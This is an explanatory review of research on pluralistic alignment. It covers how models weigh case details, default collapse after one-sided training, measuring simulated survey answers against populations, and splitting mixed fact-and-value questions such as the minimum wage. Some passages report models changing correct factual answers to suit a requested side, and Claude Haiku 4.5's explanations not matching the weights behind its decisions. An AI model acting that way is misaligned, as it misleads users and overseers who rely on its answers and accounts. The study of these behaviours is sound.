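Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether language models weigh information as an organisation does. They estimated the weight each detail of a case had in the organisation's past decisions, then gave the models the same cases and estimated the weights in their decisions. They call the match between the two sets of weights process alignment. A score of 1 means the same pattern of weights, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means opposing patterns.

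The first organisation studied was the European Court of Human Rights. On 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 for process alignment. Models with higher scores also reached the court's decision more often (r = 0.85), so accuracy was a good guide to process alignment. Telling the models how the court had weighed each factor helped some of the low-scoring ones. GPT-5.4-nano, which had the lowest score, improved by 0.91.

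Accuracy was much less informative for the other organisation, a German lender whose records date from the 1990s. Five models correctly classified between 44 and 54 per cent of applicants as good or bad risks. But DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5 per cent of applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 per cent that way. A bank that compared the two on accuracy alone would see little difference, although DeepSeek-v3.2 would reject nearly all applicants.

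This result is less surprising than it sounds. Half the applicants in the test were good risks, so a model that rejected every applicant would be right 50 per cent of the time. None of the models had learned the lender's policy, and their process alignment ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. The bank could also have spotted the difference by counting approvals.

The estimated weights were more useful for showing what the models relied on. In its past decisions, the lender had given some weight to applicants' sex and marital status, and to whether they were foreign workers. When the researchers described the lender's policy, the models relied more on legitimate information, such as the state of an applicant's bank account. They didn't rely more on sex and marital status, and four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status.

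That made the models less faithful to the lender, but a bank today would probably want them to ignore these details. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models resisted discrimination or were bad at following the policy. Either way, an organisation should give the model a policy it is willing to defend, since its past decisions may include practices it would now reject. It also shouldn't rely on the model's explanations. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, which didn't match the weights estimated from the models' decisions.

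### How training can make a model harder to steer

Training a model towards one set of values can make it worse at adopting others, even when a user asks it to. Dierking and colleagues tested this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite values. The researchers trained copies of three models to favour one side of a value, then tested them on new questions.

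The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1. A question counts in the second row only if the model followed instructions to take each side, and in the third row only if it could identify which answer matched each side.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
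| Recognises which answer matches each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse". A strong default isn't necessarily a problem if users can override it, but here they almost never could.

The loss was much smaller when the models wrote answers in their own words. When they were told to argue for the side that training had opposed, the average score a judge gave them fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 7 was full agreement with that side and 4 was neutral. The trained models could still argue for a view that they no longer picked from two options, and that ability matters more to someone who wants an essay.

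In the recognition training in the last column, the researchers taught the collapsed models to identify which answer matched each side. This restored their ability to follow instructions and mostly kept the trained default. But the training questions and the instructions had similar wording, so the models may have partly learned to handle that kind of prompt. Recognition also can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers repeated the one-sided training with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent although recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

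Developers don't usually train models on such one-sided data, but some disagreement among raters may do little to stop a model from favouring the majority side. Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 on ratings in which a quarter of the labels favoured the other side. At the strongest setting, the model chose the majority side on 93 per cent of questions, about the same as with unanimous ratings.

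Their proposed remedy for default collapse is a pluralism target, which states how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers. Training still rewards good answers, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from the target. In the best solution, the share of each perspective s is proportional to

p_R(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where p_R(s) is its share under ordinary training, q(s) is its target share, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the target counts. Suppose ordinary training would produce two perspectives in the proportions 99 to 1, and the developer wants 50 to 50. With α = 0.5, the shares would be about 91 and 9 per cent. With α = 1, they would match the target. The relative chances of different answers within each perspective stay the same.

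In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method trained a model towards one side of one value and moved its answers on another value closer to the target. The researchers haven't yet shown that it keeps models steerable.

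## When should a model reproduce a population's answers?

A model should reproduce a population's answers when the user wants to study that population and will look at many replies together. Suppose a city council plans to survey residents about car-free streets. Before paying for interviews, it could have a model answer the draft questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different resident. If a third of the simulated residents choose "other" on one question, the council has probably left out a common answer and can add it. But a resident who asks the same model whether the city should have car-free streets will read only one reply.

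### Who needs a distribution?

Researchers often call simulated survey respondents a silicon sample. They describe a person's age, sex, politics and so on in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for as many people as they need. A pilot with a silicon sample might show that nearly everyone would answer a question the same way, so it isn't worth asking. It might also help researchers estimate how many real people they need to interview to compare two groups. Both uses depend on how much the answers vary. If the model always gave the majority's answer, no question would seem worth asking.

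Social scientists also build agent-based models, in which many artificial people react to one another. A researcher might use one to study how opposition to a new bus lane would spread through a town. If a fifth of real residents would object at first but none of the simulated ones do, the researcher can't use the simulation to study how that initial opposition spreads.

Sampling can suit ordinary users too when they want variety. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, advise sampling for stories, image generation and recommendations, because tuned models tend to repeat a few ideas that score well with raters. Someone who asks for the opening of a ghost story loses nothing if the next user gets a different one, since neither will think theirs is the correct opening.

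### Why a sampled opinion misleads a user

Reproducing a population's answers can mislead users who ask for an opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people would keep its present law on assisted dying, 20 per cent would relax it and 10 per cent would repeal it. If a million users asked a chatbot that gave single answers in these proportions what the law should be, about 100,000 would be told to repeal it, with no sign that few people agree. Two friends who asked separately would get different answers 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). The 700,000 or so users who got the majority view would be no better off, because they too would get an overconfident verdict on a contested question.

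Halpern and colleagues accept this limit on their own method. They train several reward models, which are programs that score replies as human raters would, and give each a weight, instead of tuning a chatbot with just one. For any two replies, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it, which they call pairwise calibration. In tests on four datasets, just two to four reward models matched people's ratings better than any single model that always scored the majority's choice higher could.

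Each reward model can then produce its own version of the chatbot, and the system can pick one at random, according to the weights, each time someone asks a question. But Halpern and colleagues concede that calibrating the model to the population "may not always be appropriate" for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a model less useful and that an answer can seem neutral while its framing favours one side. Their concession concerns what a chatbot should tell its users, so a researcher studying opinion on assisted dying would still want the distribution.

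Sorensen and colleagues point out other problems with sampling answers in proportion to their popularity. A model that does this will often repeat a harmful opinion if many people hold it. Developers could first remove unreasonable answers, but the model would then no longer match the population. Developers would also have to choose which population to match, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious one. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected the population's answers.

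### What if the user asks what people think?

A user who asks what people think needs survey figures. For example, a good answer to "Do Europeans believe that antibiotics kill viruses?" would report that 39 per cent of respondents to the 2022 Eurobarometer survey believed this, say whom the survey covered, and add that the belief is wrong. A sampled opinion would tell the user nothing about Europeans, even if it were correct about antibiotics.

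### How to measure the distance from a population

To test whether a model matches a population, researchers often use total variation distance, the measure in the earlier example about residents with limited mobility. With P for the people's shares and Q for the model's, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum covers every possible answer y. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

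Wu and Bodhwani show how a small distance can hide a serious mistake. In their hypothetical example, people choose three answers in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. The distance is only (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody will choose the third answer, which one person in ten chose. If these were the three views on assisted dying, a simulated survey would suggest that nobody wanted to repeal the law.

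Another common measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y))

This measures how badly Q predicts answers drawn from P. It becomes infinite if Q gives no chance at all to an answer that some people choose, as in the example. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

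With base-2 logarithms, it also runs from 0 to 1. The table compares the model in the example with a second model that makes an equally large error but keeps all three views.

| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Total variation is the same for both models, while the divergence is nearly six times higher for the one that drops a view. Still, that model's divergence of 0.057 looks small on its own and doesn't show which view is missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting how the model handles rare answers alongside any overall distance. Readers also need to check which quantity a paper uses, because some report the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.24 for the first model.

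The human shares are also uncertain. If only 30 people in a group took the survey, a share of 10 per cent means three people, and another 30 might easily have included one or five. The measured distance between a model's answers and such a group's may therefore be due more to who was sampled than to the model.

### A perfect total with both groups reversed

A model can match a whole population's answers and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani give another hypothetical example, with two equal-sized groups and a question with two answers.

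| | People who choose A | Model's share for A | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose the groups are people who live in the city centre and people who drive in, and A is support for car-free streets. A council that checked only the total would think the simulation was perfect, and might then send staff to persuade city-centre residents, most of whom already support car-free streets.

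Checking each group separately would reveal this error if enough people in each group took the survey. Researchers should also check whether the model reproduces the differences between groups, since it can come fairly close to each group's answers but make the groups look more alike, or more opposed, than they are.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

A person taking a survey gives one answer, but a model can express a distribution of answers in several ways. The first uses token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answers are labelled A to D, a researcher can read the probability of each letter.

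Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If each run is separate and the researcher leaves the probabilities unadjusted, the shares of one-letter answers will approach the token probabilities. Some researchers instead ask for many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters. Each letter can then depend on the earlier ones, so the result may be quite different.

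The researcher can also ask the model to state percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This gives the model's estimate of how the population would answer without simulating individual respondents.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first compared these methods using a biased coin. They told the model how likely the coin was to land on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figures given in the prompt. The model came much closer when it wrote out a string of 30 flips or stated a percentage.

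They then tested five models on American opinion polls, international surveys and people's interest in reading 235 books. The models had to match the answers of groups such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country. The table shows the average total variation distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
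| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. All three models with a reported result did worse than this when measured by token probabilities, but better when measured by the percentages they stated. Their strings of answers scored in between, partly because the strings were short. Even 30 answers drawn from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

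Token probabilities did badly because they were concentrated on one or two options. A model may be able to report that a group is divided and still pick the same answer nearly every time it is asked for one. Temperature scaling, which spreads the probabilities more evenly, cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273 but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies based on token probabilities underestimated how much information models contain about people's opinions. That seems right, but a model that states accurate percentages may still be unable to simulate a thousand individual respondents. Someone who needs individual responses could ask the model for percentages and use an ordinary random-number program to draw responses from them, as Meister and colleagues suggest.

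Stated percentages are also a poor substitute for a survey when a user asks what people think. A distance of 0.226 means that, on average, the model put about 23 percentage points on the wrong answers. On the American polls and the book ratings, crowd workers' guesses about other people's opinions had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, since nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other.

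The errors included stereotypes. When asked how likely they were to read a given book, 33 per cent of real Democrats answered "very unlikely", compared with 13 per cent of the Democrats the models simulated from a description alone. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions made this gap much smaller. A council with an old transport survey should therefore include its results in the prompt.

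The order and labels of the options can also affect a model's answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison with US Census Bureau data that measured models' bias towards the option labelled A. Shuffling the options between runs helps separate this bias from an opinion.

### What SimBench measures

Different studies use different questions and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put 20 datasets into one format and tested 45 models. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles. In its basic form, a model's score on a question is

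S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

where U gives every option an equal share. A perfect match scores 100, a model that does no better than equal shares scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. In practice, the benchmark replaces TV(P, U) with its average over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people themselves are evenly divided.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means that its distance from the human answers was on average about 59 per cent of what equal shares would give. The score doesn't measure how far a model is from equal shares, so it doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the model's predictions were closer to equal shares than to the human answers. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

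A high score doesn't guarantee that a simulation is safe to use. In the example where the model drops one of three views, TV(P, U) is 0.367, so the basic formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.367) ≈ 73. That is far above the best model's average, even though the model omits a view held by a tenth of the population.

The models did best on ordinary questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting choices in gambles or moral dilemmas. On belief in conspiracies, manipulative personality traits and humour, even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues think that training models to behave well may make people with such beliefs and traits harder to simulate. Reasoning for longer before answering didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower when it did.

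Models were worse at simulating particular groups than the population as a whole. For five of the leading models, scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious the group was, and by 1.2 points when it specified gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so scores would probably fall less on a typical survey.

These models are well over a year old. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better, but the gains from size alone were diminishing.

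### Why training for conversation can favour ranges

SimBench also compares 13 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly a 76 to 24 split. On more evenly divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

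Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Tuned models follow instructions better, which raised their scores by an estimated 6.5 points, but their answers are less spread out, which lowered them by 1.7 points. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the method, because the researchers read the base models' distributions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

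The same caution applies to the 2024 roadmap, in which Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning nearly always moved models further from survey answers. For one version of Llama 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. But according to *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024), the roadmap's measurements used token probabilities, which can make a tuned model look less informed than it is.

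Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model can't answer "it depends". In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) let models answer in their own words. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to a small Llama 2 model before and after tuning for chat, collected five replies to each, and had GPT-4 classify them as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Before tuning, most replies took one side, and replies to the same question often differed. After tuning, the model answered "both" much more often, its five replies were more alike, and their average length rose from 37 words to 412.

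Some of the variety that the base model showed across replies appeared within single replies from the chat model instead. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. On a separate set of open-ended questions, they also found that what the chat model left out of the base model's replies was usually unhelpful.

The way developers collect ratings probably explains part of the shift. A rater comparing two replies can favor the one that covers more, but she can't tell from them whether a thousand replies would divide the way the public does, so her rating can't reward that. Unless developers add something like Dierking and colleagues' pluralism target, tuning does little to preserve a distribution of answers.

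The shift helps users who want advice on a contested question, but "both" isn't always a good answer. One question in this test asked whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting two sides of that would be false balance. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the shift may differ today.

### Can simulated respondents replace real ones?

As *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts, Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. But in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers could misrepresent how much opinions vary, both in the whole population and within groups. A simulation can therefore get a survey's main result right and still be unsuitable for studying disagreement.

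Later work found similar problems. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes research by Boelaert and colleagues, who compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with people's. The models' answers varied too little, and their biases changed from topic to topic. The researchers call this "machine bias". It is hard to correct because an adjustment that works for questions about immigration may make answers about health care worse.

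Models may also do well on familiar questions because they have seen the results of earlier polls. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns built simulated copies of survey respondents. The copies came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. More data and bigger models didn't help. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company with an interest in showing that real respondents are still necessary. Still, we would expect this pattern if the models were partly repeating published polls. That matters because researchers need simulations most for questions nobody has asked before.

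A fair test therefore uses questions whose results aren't yet public. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses a preregistered prospective test, in which researchers commit to their predictions or analysis before they have the human results. The council could run a small version by recording the model's predictions for its new questions and then interviewing a hundred residents. If the predictions were poor, the council would know not to rely on the model for the rest of the survey.

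Simulation is less risky for finding flaws in a questionnaire than for estimating public opinion. If a simulated resident misreads a question, the council can check the wording and judge whether real people might do the same. It has no similar way to check a simulated estimate of how many residents support the scheme. Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion polls in the United States, has tested simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reports. It says studies have found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate disagreement.

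Even if simulations were accurate, there would still be reasons to ask people. Pew regards hearing from real people as a central purpose of polling, and Hu and colleagues warn that replacing them could deny marginalised communities a chance to influence decisions that affect them. A resident who answers the council's survey can also tell it something no one has written down, such as that the proposed car-free street is the only way to get a wheelchair to the clinic.

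## How should a prompt that mixes question types be answered?

A model should split a mixed prompt into separate questions, answer each in the form that suits it, and explain how the answers fit together. Suppose a user asks, "Is organic food worth the extra money?" Laboratory tests can show whether organic carrots contain more vitamins, and farm inspections can show how much room the hens have. How much the hens' comfort is worth depends on the user's values, and only she knows what she can afford. A plain yes or no would hide these differences, and "People disagree about organic food" would treat the vitamin content as a matter of opinion.

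One way to find the parts of a mixed prompt is to imagine two people who give opposite answers and ask what could make them agree. If a measurement could, they disagree about a fact. If they would still disagree after seeing the same measurements, their values probably differ. If they have different things in mind, such as eggs and carrots, the prompt is underspecified.

### Splitting "Should the minimum wage be raised?"

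This short question contains at least five others.

| Part | Type | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which minimum wage, and how large a rise? | Underspecified | A stated assumption, or a question to the user |
| Would low-paid workers earn more? | Settled for most who keep their jobs | Single answer |
| Would some lose their jobs? | Contested because of the evidence | Range, with the weight of evidence |
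| Would poverty fall? | Contested because of the evidence | Range, with the weight of evidence |
| Are the gains worth the losses? | Contested because of values | Range |

There is good evidence on how minimum wages affect pay. According to the US Congressional Budget Office's online tool *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, a higher federal minimum wage would raise the earnings of most low-wage workers. Customers bear some of the cost. Dube and Lindner (2024) survey the research in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* and conclude that it is relatively clear on how employers pass higher wages on in their prices.

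Economists have argued for more than a century about how a minimum wage affects jobs. If employers compete for workers, a higher minimum makes labour more expensive and they hire less of it. But an employer with enough market power can hold wages down, and a higher minimum may then raise pay without reducing employment.

To compare studies, Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, use the ratio

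OWE = (% change in a group's employment) / (% change in its average wage)

The median estimate from 72 published studies is −0.13, which means that if a higher minimum wage raises a group's average pay by 10 per cent, the group's employment falls by 1.3 per cent and its total earnings rise by about 8.7 per cent. At −1, job losses would cancel the gain. The median is 0.02 for the 21 published studies that cover low-wage workers broadly instead of just teenagers or restaurant staff, which means practically no job losses. The collection leaves out studies that don't measure the effect on wages. Dube and Zipperer themselves read one of these, by Meer and West, as implying very large job losses.

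The economist David Neumark and a colleague reviewed scores of studies and found that two-thirds reported job losses, as did 85 per cent of those they considered more credible (slides published by the Hoover Institution, 2022). This summary is compatible with the earlier one, despite seeming to differ, since most studies could find a loss and most of the losses could still be modest.

More recent work also disputes the size of the losses. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalysed 138 state-level minimum wage rises between 1979 and 2016 that an influential study had found caused no job losses. That study measured employment as a share of the population. If a state goes from 1,000 jobs and 2,000 people to 980 jobs and 1,960 people, the share stays at 50 per cent even though 20 jobs have gone. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held the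 population constant, they found significant job losses.

Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and there is a reason to adjust for population. If people leave a state because of its house prices, some jobs will go with them whatever happens to the minimum wage. Still, the criticism also affects Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, which reports that restaurant pay has grown about 7.7 per cent more since 2013 in states that raised their minimum, while employment changed by only 0.3 per cent, give or take 3.3 points. Dube measures employment per head too, so this result can't settle the argument.

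Maurer (2024), in *Minimum Wage Proposal Would Reduce Poverty but Cost Jobs, CBO Says*, written for the human-resources association SHRM, reports the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) estimates of the effects of raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 an hour by 2029. CBO's average estimate was that 700,000 workers would lose their jobs, and its median estimate was 500,000. The average is higher because there is a significant chance of much larger losses. CBO also estimated that 400,000 people would leave poverty. But Neumark and Wohl (2026), in *Do Minimum Wages Help Workers in Poor and Low-Income Families?*, find that minimum wages have reduced employment and earnings among low-wage workers in poor families, so the effect on poverty is also contested.

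### The full answer

A model could put these parts together as follows:

> I'll assume you mean the US federal minimum wage. Raising it would increase pay for most low-wage workers who keep their jobs, and customers would pay some of the cost through higher prices. Economists disagree about how many jobs would be lost. Most published studies find small losses or none, but a new analysis of some of the same data finds significant ones. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a gradual rise to $17 an hour would eliminate about 700,000 jobs and lift 400,000 people out of poverty, though both figures are very uncertain. Even if those estimates are right, people can disagree about whether the rise is worth it. You might support it if you care most about the total earnings of low-paid workers, or oppose it if you think it's wrong for some of them to lose their jobs so that others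 earn more. If job losses turned out to be close to zero, that objection would be much weaker, but business owners and customers would still bear the cost. A smaller rise would probably carry less risk. If you have a particular state or amount in mind, I can be more specific.

The last paragraph connects the parts by explaining which facts matter to which view, so the user can see how a new study on jobs should affect her opinion. For example, someone who opposes all wage regulation on principle needn't change her mind, whatever the study finds.

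The answer also limits the uncertainty to the question about jobs. If the model wrote that "economists disagree about the minimum wage", the user might think they also disagree about whether it raises anyone's pay. If the model gave CBO's figures and concluded from them that the rise was a good idea, it would have made the value judgement for her without stating it.

### Can facts and values really be separated?

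According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Milton Friedman thought in the 1950s that people who disagreed about the minimum wage mostly disagreed about its effects. He hoped that research on those effects could narrow the debate, but people still disagree.

A critic might say that values already enter into how the facts are described. In 2024, for example, California introduced a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains. According to City Journal, a study found that it raised fast-food wages by about 8 per cent and cut employment by roughly 3 per cent, or 18,000 jobs. That gives an OWE slightly closer to zero than −0.4, which Dube and Zipperer would classify as a small effect at most. "A small effect on jobs" and "18,000 jobs lost" can both describe this result, but each encourages a different verdict.

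Dube and Zipperer acknowledge that their categories are partly subjective. The choice of measure also involves values, because when the measure is total earnings, one worker's raise can make up for another's lost job. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that scientists have to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to accept it, and that this should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Some words also mix description with judgement. Calling a wage "exploitative" both describes how the employer sets it and condemns it.

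These arguments show that a model can't completely separate facts from values, but a partial separation still helps. The model can give the number of jobs and the change in total earnings, and let the user decide whether either is small. It can give an advocate's definition of exploitation before discussing whether a particular wage meets it. Supporters and opponents of the California law could then both check the description, even if they would have put different figures first.

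They would also see more clearly what they still disagree about. According to The Sling, an economics site, the economist Alex Tabarrok cited two estimates for the California law, a 2.7 per cent fall in fast-food employment and a 3.3 per cent rise in the price of eating out, and concluded that it wasn't "a big win for workers". The Sling's writer disagreed. A reader could accept both estimates and still side with either Tabarrok or The Sling's writer, depending on how she weighs higher pay for most fast-food workers against lost jobs and higher meal prices.

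### Vaccines, loaded questions and fiction

A user who asks "Are childhood vaccines safe, and should schools require them?" has asked a settled question and a contested one. The model should say that the recommended vaccines are safe for nearly all children and mention the rare serious reactions. It can then set out the main views on school requirements. Safety matters to that debate but doesn't decide it, since a parent may trust a vaccine and still think the state shouldn't require it. The argument for a requirement also varies with the disease. Vaccinating one pupil against measles helps protect the others, but tetanus doesn't spread between people, so requiring that vaccine mainly protects the child who gets it.

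A loaded question contains an assumption that the user may not have noticed. If a user asks "Why do schools still teach evolution when scientists have abandoned it?", giving any reason would confirm a false assumption. The model should first correct it, since scientists haven't abandoned evolution. It can then address what the user may have heard, for example that biologists still debate how much of evolution is due to natural selection and how much to chance.

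If a question's assumption is contested rather than false, the model should say that it is contested without rejecting it. "How many jobs did California's fast-food wage destroy?" assumes it destroyed some. A good answer would give the estimate of 18,000 and add that economists disagree about whether such wage increases reduce employment. A question can also assume a value judgement, as in "Why does the law let women murder their babies?" The model can explain the law and the disagreement over the moral status of a fetus without calling abortion murder or lecturing the user for doing so.

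Fictional characters can get facts wrong, but a request for a story may include a part that isn't fiction. If a user wants a story narrated by a man who thinks the Moon landings were faked, followed by an afterword on the history of the Apollo missions, the narrator can deny the landings but the afterword should be accurate. The model should also check whether the story is really fiction. A page of medical advice that begins "Dr Smith said" is still medical advice, and a reader who came across it elsewhere could follow it and get hurt.

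Persuasive essays are harder because they must take one side, and some conclusions have no honest case. The model can check whether the argument still works when every premise is true. An essay for abolishing the minimum wage can rely on lost jobs and employers' freedom to agree terms with their workers, but an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism has to misstate the evidence. The model could instead offer an essay on a related claim that can be defended honestly, such as that parents should have the right to refuse vaccines. If the user is studying propaganda, it could write a short example that marks each false premise. A polished, unmarked essay would be riskier, since Costello and colleagues found that models could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

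### When the user wants one word

Users sometimes ask for a one-word answer to a contested question, such as "Is abortion justified? Yes or no." A one-word verdict would be overconfident and leave no room for reasons. The model can still be brief by answering in one sentence, such as "It depends mainly on the moral status of the fetus and the woman's claim over her own body, and people reasonably disagree about both." A developer whose software accepts only "yes" or "no" could add "contested" as a third option.

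In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested how six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer such requests. The 160 prompts covered ten topics, and each stated the user's belief and asked for "Yes" or "No" with a brief explanation. The researchers counted a reply as balanced if it didn't commit to either answer. Across topics, models and settings, the rate of balanced replies was usually zero and never above 11 per cent. Models showed a clear tendency to avoid a direct answer only on abortion and LGBT rights. Even on abortion, 9.6 per cent of replies were balanced when the prompt just stated the user's view, and 2.7 per cent when it also asked for reasons on one side.

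These low rates partly measure how well models follow instructions, since the prompts asked for a yes or no. The study did not test how the same models would reply if they could answer freely. It also treats balance on abortion and on LGBT rights as the same behaviour, although the LGBT rights question was whether LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life. Many people would consider that settled and a balanced reply a mistake.

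Half of the prompts also combined two types of request, which the models handled badly. These prompts contained an instruction to focus on reasons for or against the user's belief, followed by a direct question, such as whether DNA carries genetic information. The instruction calls for one side's case, but the question has a factual answer. A model could give the best reasons it can find for the requested side, say that they fail, and then answer the question correctly.

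The request for one-sided reasons often changed the models' answers. A model that ignored the request would still agree with the requested side half the time and score 0.5. The models scored 0.63 on biology, 0.68 on physics and 0.75 on maths. If they were always right when asked for reasons supporting the correct answer, then when asked for reasons supporting the wrong one, they gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on biology and half the time on maths. The maths result may exaggerate the problem, because the question was whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, and some models answered no by citing triangles on curved surfaces, where they don't. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. Stating the user's belief without asking for one-sided reasons had much less effect, with scores between 0.43 and 0.57 across the ten topics.

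### The same words in different settings

The right form can also depend on where someone asks the question. The table shows four settings for "Should the minimum wage be raised?"

| Setting | Good answer |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | The main views and evidence, with sources, for readers the model can't question |
| Classroom | The evidence and the best reasons on each side, leaving pupils to weigh them |
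| Office of a campaign for a higher minimum | The case for raising it, with accurate figures |
| Survey laboratory | "Yes" or "No", as one simulated respondent |

The prompt alone doesn't show the setting, so the organisation that provides the model should describe the setting in the model's standing instructions. A political campaign, for example, might state there that its staff use the model to draft leaflets. Staff then don't have to repeat this in every request, or leave the model to infer their politics from how they write.

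The setting changes the form of the answer but usually not the facts in it. If CBO's estimate of job losses belongs in the encyclopedia article, the campaign's staff should also be able to get it when they ask what their opponents will say. The survey laboratory is an exception, because a simulated respondent may believe the minimum wage is already $17, and correcting that belief would spoil the data. In a classroom, the model can hold back a settled answer at first and give pupils hints, as the maths teacher does in Warnick and Smith's example.

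An answer written for one setting can cause problems in another. For example, the campaign's leaflet would mislead readers if someone pasted it into the encyclopedia, even though every figure in it was correct.

### A range of views within a tradition

Some questions need two forms of answer at once. Suppose a user asks, "Does Jewish law allow me to donate my heart when I die?" She has chosen a perspective, but people who share it disagree. Many rabbis allow heart donation because they accept brain death as death and regard saving a life as a duty. Others believe that a person is alive while the heart still beats, so removing it would be killing. A good answer would explain both views and suggest that she ask her own rabbi. It would leave out views from outside the tradition, such as "It's your body, so it's your choice."

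Coverage and validity can be measured here too, but the reference set has to come from the tradition. Suppose the public holds five views on heart donation and only two of them have support in Jewish law. A reply with all five would score 1 on both measures for the public as a whole. For this user, its coverage would still be 1, but its validity would be 2/5 = 0.4.

Researchers have hardly begun to test this combination. Wu and Bodhwani found four papers that met their criteria for work on Overton pluralism, and all four used the views of a general population. They found no eligible work on the range of views within a country or subgroup, though their criteria were strict and they don't claim that nobody has studied it. They propose a benchmark that would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question and record which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A model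 would get no credit for a stereotype that the group's members didn't support.

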